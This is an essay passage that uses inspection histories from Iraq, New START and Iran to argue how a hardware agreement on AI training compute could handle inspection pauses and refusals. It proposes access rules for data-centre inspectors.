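In Iraq the inspectors got in quickly, but governments disagreed about what their findings meant. On 8 November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and demanded immediate access to every site. Inspections resumed on 27 November. On 27 January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspectors, reported that Iraq was cooperating fairly well on access but had failed to account for many old weapons. One Iraqi document revealed a discrepancy of about 6,500 chemical bombs, which could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix regarded the bombs as unaccounted for but did not treat the discrepancy as proof that they existed.

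The American and British governments treated such gaps as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. On 5 February the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, showed the Security Council intelligence that he said proved it. On 7 March Blix said that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, and the head of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons before the war.

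Iraq destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and couldn't later prove that it had. An operator that scrapped 12 failed chips on its own would have the same difficulty.

The inspections lasted 111 days, almost as long as the 113 days that 20 linked pods need for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Investigators at a data centre could take months to investigate a discrepancy only if the suspect pods stayed disconnected in the meantime. Otherwise, the operator could finish the run and remove the cables while the investigation continued.

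### The end of inspections under New START

The United States and Russia agreed to pause their New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, when the United States was trying to restart them, Russia withdrew its sites from inspection. It argued that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from visiting American sites. The United States denied this. In November, Russia postponed talks that could have settled the dispute.

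In January 2023 the US State Department found Russia in breach of its duty to allow inspections under the New START treaty. The department said it couldn't confirm that Russia was complying with the treaty's limit on warheads, but didn't claim that Russia had broken it. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the following month, though Russia said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without another inspection.

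The pause began for a reason both sides accepted, and it had no fixed end date. A hardware agreement should make any pause expire after a few weeks unless both sides renew it, and require remote checks during the pause.

Satellites could do some of the missile inspectors' work, but they can't see the cables linking pods inside a data centre. In nearly six years without visits, an operator with 20 linked pods could complete about 19 runs of 10^25 FLOP, one after another, and remove the cables the afternoon before inspections resumed.

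### Whether a refusal should count as a violation

A cheat who expects inspectors will compare the cost of refusing them with the cost of being caught. Let R be the penalty for refusing, P the penalty for a proven violation and q the chance that the visit finds it. If these penalties are all that matters, refusing is the cheaper choice whenever

R < q × P.

At the example site, q is 0.95 for a violation involving 20 pods. A company that would lose $9 billion if caught would therefore refuse an inspection unless refusing cost more than $8.55 billion. With a smaller penalty for refusing, inspectors would get in only where the operator had little to hide. This is the best argument for treating a refusal as a violation. A refusal is also easy to prove, because it requires no laboratory analysis.

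A state may have a secret unrelated to the agreement, such as a military computing centre in the same building. If the secret is worth more to it than R, it will refuse an inspection even though it has broken no other rule. A state under attack may also fear that inspectors' reports will help an enemy choose targets.

The case of Iraq is a reason not to infer too much from a lack of cooperation. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told American interrogators that he had worried more about showing Iran how weak Iraq was than about the consequences of keeping inspectors out.

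Iran is a current example of a refusal with a disputed motive. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran hasn't let inspectors return to them. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA visited only the Bushehr power plant between February 2026, when the latest war began, and mid-November. The agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation but said it couldn't conclude that Iran hadn't diverted declared nuclear material.

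The two arguments are compatible if the agreement treats a refusal as a breach of the duty to give access, but not as proof of hidden chips or cables. The IAEA's board made a similar distinction in 1993, as did the State Department in 2023. The penalty for refusing would still have to be nearly as large as the penalty for cheating, or cheats would refuse inspections. That would be harsh on a state that refused only to protect a secret unrelated to cheating, so the access rules need to leave such a state very little reason to refuse.

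### Access rules that narrow the excuse

Managed access, which lets a state cover unrelated equipment, removes much of the excuse for refusing an inspection. The Iran deal let Iran propose another way to resolve a concern, but only one that would enable the IAEA to verify that nothing forbidden was there. Such a rule gives a state some say in how inspectors verify compliance without letting it refuse verification.

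The Iran deal also required the IAEA to give written reasons for requesting access, and allowed it to use that access only to check for undeclared nuclear material or activities that broke the deal. The same rules for hardware inspections would make it harder for a state to claim that an inspection was a pretext for spying.

The agreement could also answer North Korea's objections in advance. It should say that military sites aren't exempt and that inspectors may use information from governments. To guard against invented intelligence, it could require some independent support for a tip, such as a power reading or a discrepancy from an earlier visit, before inspectors enter a military site.

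Travel problems are easier to prevent. The Iran deal required Iran to give IAEA inspectors long-term visas and workspace at or near nuclear sites. With both, an AI inspectorate wouldn't have to wait for flights, or for visas as the IAEA did in August 1993.

The agreement could allow a state to keep inspectors out for a few hours if it disconnected the suspect pods and let inspectors watch the exits. Unplugging a pod's external cable reveals nothing about the chips, the code or the customers. If the state objected that its army was using the pod, it could move the army's work to a spare pod that inspectors had already checked. If it refused that too, it could no longer plausibly claim that it was only protecting a secret.
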